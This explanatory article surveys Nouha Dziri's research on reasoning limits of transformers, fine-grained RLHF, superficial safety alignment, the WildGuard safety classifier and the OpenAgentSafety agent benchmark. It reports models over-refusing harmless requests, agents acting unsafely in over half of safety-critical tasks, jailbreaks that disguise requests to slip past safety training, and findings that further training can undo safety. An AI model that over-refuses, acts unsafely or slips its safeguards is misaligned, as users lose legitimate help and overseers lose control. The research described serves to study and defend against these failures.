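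2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it suddenly shot up. By the end, the model could solve the whole family.

Dziri's team had looked for this kind of grokking in 2023 and not found it, though they used a different model, task and kind of training. The new result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before, but the method failed on a harder family of the same puzzles.

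The team also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, it succeeded 60–70% of the time on problems that combined skills it had practised separately, up from almost zero. That is far better than the results in OMEGA, perhaps because parts of a program are easier to join than steps of mathematical reasoning. The success rate on problems that needed a new kind of solution stayed near zero, as in OMEGA.

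### Replies to the 2023 claim

Some failures turned out to have simple fixes. Tom Goldstein and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave a transformer extra information about each digit's position in the numbers it was learning to add, according to Quanta Magazine. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with 3% without the change. Addition is easier than multiplication, but this is the kind of generalisation to longer problems that *Faith and Fate* did not find.

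Other work supports the idea of a limit. The same article reports a December 2024 proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that transformers with many layers cannot solve certain compositional tasks. A larger model can solve harder problems, but some problems are too hard for a model of any given size. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers handle a wider class of problems, at least in principle.

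Three papers from November 2026 examine when trained reasoning carries over. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) studied models that had practised every kind of step but never the whole problem. They proved that the error on the whole problem is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, times a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. In their experiments, models trained on short chains of steps could solve longer ones, provided their working recorded the current state of the problem. This contradicts the strongest reading of *Faith and Fate*, that models cannot learn steps and then combine them in new ways. But Liang, Yuan and Zhou also constructed a case in which every error reaches the final answer, so the concern that errors accumulate remains.

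*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the common claim among researchers that supervised fine-tuning leads to memorisation while reinforcement learning leads to generalisation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, as Dziri's team had done with GPT-3. Hou and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Fine-tuning carried over less well than reinforcement learning when it used one correct solution per question, equally well when it used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had (about 138,000), and better when it also used a suitable mix of sources. The larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods. Dziri's team had trained GPT-3 in 2023 on at most one fixed procedure per task, so its failure may reflect narrow data as much as the limits of transformers. However, Hou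 and colleagues did not test larger versions of the same problem, which is where GPT-3 failed.

The third paper is closer to Dziri's original concern. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several inputs that would produce a given output. After reinforcement learning, the model was right about 90% of the time on problems like those in training, and it worked backwards from the output in 85% of cases. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried every possibility instead, and its accuracy on the most unfamiliar set was 6%. The model had therefore learned a sound method but often failed to apply it to harder problems. Adding problems with a single solution to the training largely fixed this, nearly doubling the model's use of the method on those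 problems.

### What has been overtaken, and what is still disputed

The scores in *Faith and Fate* are for models from early 2023, and those in OMEGA are for models from early 2025, so neither set shows what the best systems can do now. The prediction that errors would keep transformers from solving long, unfamiliar problems no longer holds either. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system can therefore produce a long argument with no wrong steps. The prediction also assumed that mistakes go unrepaired, but a checker like Lean allows them to be found and fixed.

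The 2026 results are also evidence against the idea that models only recombine familiar fragments. One result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with the AI model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Researchers still disagree about how reliably a model can apply a skill to unfamiliar problems. A mathematical discovery needs only one successful attempt, and a checker can discard the failures, but someone who asks a model an ordinary question usually gets a single, unchecked answer. The controlled studies by Dziri's collaborators and by Pang and Wang are more relevant to ordinary questions, and they found that transfer depends heavily on the task and the training. But the researchers trained small models, with four to seven billion parameters,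 so their results don't show how often the largest models of late 2026 fail in the same way.

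## What has Dziri contributed to the safety and alignment of language models?

Dziri's other line of work at Ai2 aims to keep language models from giving false or dangerous answers, which even models that reason well can do. Dziri is the last author of WildGuard, a tool that checks conversations for harm, and a middle author of most of the other papers.

### Scoring an answer piece by piece

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare whole answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that gives each new answer a single score, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If a long answer mixes true and false sentences, the single score doesn't show which sentences are false.

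Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored the parts separately. Dziri is fourth of the nine authors. In one example, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, and the model replies in two sentences:

| Sentence in the reply | Relevance | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Water takes longer to boil at high altitudes. | +0.3 | −0.5 |
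| The reason is that it boils at a lower temperature there. | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The reply as a whole also earns +0.3 for completeness. Only the first sentence, which is false, loses points for inaccuracy. Ordinary RLHF gives the entire reply −0.35, which discourages the true sentence along with the false one.

A separate reward model produces each kind of score. The reward after each token (a word or part of a word) is

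*r* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*R*ₖ − β log(*P* / *P*₀).

*R*ₖ is the score that reward model *k* gives a passage if the token ends that passage, and zero otherwise. The weights *w*ₖ set how much each kind of error matters. *P* is the probability that the language model now gives the token, and *P*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, so the last term discourages the language model from straying too far from its original way of writing.

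The team first used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per output and to 0.081 with one score per sentence. They then trained T5 to answer questions from supplied passages. Workers marked any fact that the passages did not support as an error, much as in FaithDial.

Human judges compared answers from the new method and ordinary RLHF on 200 questions. The new method's answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and they contained fewer factual errors. The judges preferred the new method's answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF answers in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

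The reward models made many mistakes. The one for facts was right 77.8% of the time, and it often failed on sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. BEGIN had found the same weakness in automatic measures of faithfulness.

Improving answers on one aim can also make them worse on another. When the team raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became shorter, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factually sound fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. Developers can therefore adjust the weights to get either brief answers or fuller, more accurate ones.

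Dziri also worked on three larger post-training and model projects, according to author lists on dblp. RewardBench, on which Dziri is seventh of 12 authors, tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers when the difference is subtle but checkable, such as a bug in a program. Tülu 3, on which Dziri is ninth of 23, is a project on open post-training methods. Dziri has described co-leading safety and post-training for the OLMo model family, and is 18th of 39 authors on the OLMo 2 report. That part of the author list is alphabetical, so the position doesn't indicate how much Dziri contributed.

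### Is alignment training superficial?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked what this kind of training changes. Dziri is fourth of the eight authors. The team compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, which further training has turned into assistants. The comparison works like this:

1. The aligned model answers a question.
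2. At each point in the answer, the base model reads the question and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
3. The team checks where the aligned model's actual choice falls in that ranking. If it comes first, training has not changed the preferred token at that point. If it comes fourth or lower, the team counts a shift.

Across 1,000 questions put to a base Llama 2 model and its aligned version, the aligned model's next token was also the base model's most likely one 77.7% of the time, and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly on words that set the tone or introduce a caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they differed more often near the start of an answer. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model also ranked first the words for the breed's name and most of the facts about it.

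The team concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. They then tried to get the same style without further training, using a method called URIAL that puts instructions and three fixed example answers before the user's question. With strong base models, it matched or beat the trained assistants Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on the team's own test.

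But counting tokens probably understates what training does for safety, because changing a few words can decide whether a dangerous request gets an answer. In step 2, the base model continues an answer that the aligned model has started. If that answer starts with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the natural continuation is a refusal, so most of the later tokens count as unchanged even though training caused the refusal.

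Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a response, which makes the protection fragile. They link this to many known weaknesses, including that further training on harmless material can undo a model's safety.

In September 2024 Dziri published a blog post titled "Current Paradigms of LLMs Safety Alignment are superficial". Its title makes a stronger claim than the 2023 paper's, because it criticises current methods as a whole, and a narrower one, because it is specifically about safety.

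*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* disputes part of this. Its method isolates what a model gains from simple changes to its final choice of tokens, then compares a model that has only this superficial part with a fully aligned one. The superficial part accounted for much of alignment but was "not the whole story", since tasks that need reasoning or an understanding of context relied on something deeper. This counts against the broad conclusion of Lin and colleagues, but much less against Dziri's title, because the superficial share was especially large in safety tasks.

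The same study found that developers can extract the superficial part from a small model to align a larger one, or use it to restore a model that has lost its alignment. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, which other researchers presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, extends the idea. It proposes that safety training teaches a model to make a single choice, whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and that a few components of the network are enough to maintain this behaviour.

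Rel-A.I. examined how a model's phrasing changes people's reliance on it. Kaitlyn Zhou was the first author and Dziri the fourth of six. In an April 2025 post, Dziri wrote that people relied on models 30% more when the models used expressions such as "Sure, happy to help", even though the answer was wrong, and 10% more when the task involved mathematics. She didn't specify in the post whether these were relative increases or percentage points. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NAACL 2025.

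Lin and colleagues found that alignment training adds wording like these friendly openings. Training a model to sound helpful may therefore also make its mistakes more persuasive.

### WildGuard: checking requests and replies

If safety training is fragile, a second model can check the conversation from outside. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built an open tool for this. Kavel Rao and Seungju Han share first authorship. WildGuard makes three judgements:

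- whether the user's request is harmful
- whether the model's reply is harmful
- whether the model refused

The third is necessary because a harmless reply can still be a bad one. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, a model may mistake this for a request for violence and refuse. Neither the refusal nor the correct answer is harmful, so a tool that looks only for harm cannot tell them apart or detect that a model is refusing too much.

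To train and test WildGuard, the team assembled about 92,000 labelled examples. The harmful requests cover 13 kinds of risk in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. The team paired them with harmless requests that look dangerous or deal with sensitive subjects. Some requests of each kind are direct, while others are written as jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. The team then had several language models write both a refusal and a compliant reply to many of the requests. They also added real conversations and examples from older datasets.

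GPT-4 labelled much of the training data. When the team checked 500 of these examples, its labels matched the human majority on 92% of requests, 82% of judgements about harmful replies and 95% of refusals. People labelled the separate test set, with three annotators for each item. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on refusals but only 0.55 on harmful requests and 0.50 on harmful replies. Careful readers often disagree about what is harmful, which limits what any score on those two judgements can show.

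The next table gives F1 scores on a test of replies to requests that are harmful or only look harmful. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score.

| Tool | Harmful replies | Refusals, all requests | Refusals, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.7 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 98.1 | 95.4 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 90.8 | 64.1 | 85.0 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref | – | 74.3 | 80.5 |
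| Keyword list | – | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 46.6 | 58.6 | 70.5 |

WildGuard was the best at spotting harmful replies, but GPT-4 was better at recognising refusals. WildGuard's lead over the other open tools on refusals is partly due to the test. Llama-Guard2 has no category for refusals, so the team counted any reply it judged safe as a refusal, which mislabels harmless answers to harmless questions. On harmful requests alone, where that rule makes more sense, WildGuard's lead over Llama-Guard2 shrinks from about 29 points to 8.

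Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard, a small open tool, beat ten other open tools on all three judgements across the new test set and ten public ones. It also beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, by up to 3.9% at identifying disguised harmful requests.

WildGuard, used as a filter between users and a model, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4% without making the model refuse too many harmless requests. Its performance elsewhere would depend on the attacks. Ai2 published the tool and its data, so other researchers can check the work, but attackers can also study what the filter misses. The companion paper, WildTeaming, is about finding weaknesses in models' defences so that developers can fix them.

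### When a model can act

WildGuard checks text, but an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can do harm through its actions even if everything it writes looks harmless. Dziri presented a way to test for this in *OpenAgentSafety*, a talk at a workshop on computer-using agents in the summer of 2025. The paper has seven authors. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya is first and Dziri is fifth.

The test gives an agent real tools inside a simulated setting and more than 350 multi-turn tasks covering eight categories of risk. Somebody is trying to cause harm in only some of the tasks, so an agent has to avoid its own mistakes as well as resist misuse. The team tested five leading models and found unsafe behaviour in over half of the safety-critical tasks.

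That rate applies to situations where safety was at stake, so it doesn't mean that agents behave unsafely half the time in ordinary use. The models are also more than a year old. Dziri concluded from the results that developers urgently need to prioritize safety alongside performance.

### Whose values should a model reflect?

All of these methods assume that people agree on what a good answer is, but people disagree on many moral and political questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), with Taylor Sorensen as first author and Dziri as tenth of 12, defines three versions of it.

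An Overton pluralistic model describes the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular point of view on request, such as a Buddhist's or a cattle farmer's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a given population does. If 30% of that population think eating meat is wrong, the model should give that answer about 30% of the time.

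The three versions suit different purposes. Someone seeking advice may want to see the whole range of answers, while a researcher using a model to simulate a survey needs the proportions to be right. Depending on the version, the developer also has to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints a user may request, or which population to match.

The paper also proposes three kinds of test. The first scores a model on several aims at once. The second checks whether users can adjust how it balances competing aims, as Wu and colleagues did by changing the weights on their reward models. The third represents the ratings of a varied jury of people instead of averaging them into a single judgement.

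Sorensen and colleagues argue that current alignment methods may be fundamentally limited for this purpose. They present evidence, from their own experiments and other research, that standard training might make models less distributionally pluralistic. For example, if 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% another, a model trained only to maximise approval does best by always giving the first, which leaves out the minority view.

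*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is about a related problem, that language models give similar answers even to open-ended requests, where many different answers would be equally good. If different models converge in this way, switching between them may not give a user a wider range of views. Liwei Jiang is the paper's first author, Dziri the sixth of ten and Choi the last.

### Policy reports and personal statements

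Dziri has put her name to two joint policy reports, but neither shows her own view on each point. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore in April 2025. It has more than 80 authors, and Dziri appears in the alphabetical part of the list. According to its abstract in Mila's directory entry, it divides safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. It takes a defence-in-depth approach, using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster.

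In a May 2025 post, Dziri called contributing to the report a "great pleasure" but did not say which parts she worked on or which priorities mattered most to her. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which takes account of the wider use of autonomous agents and growing misuse.

The other joint report is the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, published in 2025. Dziri is listed fourth of 20 authors, but the order is nearly alphabetical from her name onward, so her position is weak evidence of how much she contributed. In a post on 21 November 2024, she said she had led the sessions on the safety of AI agents at the convening, which she described as a Columbia and Mozilla event.

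Dziri's homepage describes OLMo as "truly open", and she worked on WildGuard, a safety tool that is publicly available along with its data. But she doesn't appear to have said publicly whether some models are too dangerous to release openly.

Dziri made her clearest personal statement on governance in the same November 2024 post, about eight months before the OpenAgentSafety paper appeared. She wrote that she met Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, at the convening and that they discussed "the urgency of regulatory frameworks to enable safe deployment of agents". The wording supports both regulation and the use of agents, since the rules are meant to make deployment safe. Dziri does not specify in the post what the rules should require, who should enforce them, or whether they should apply to the companies that build agents or those that use them.
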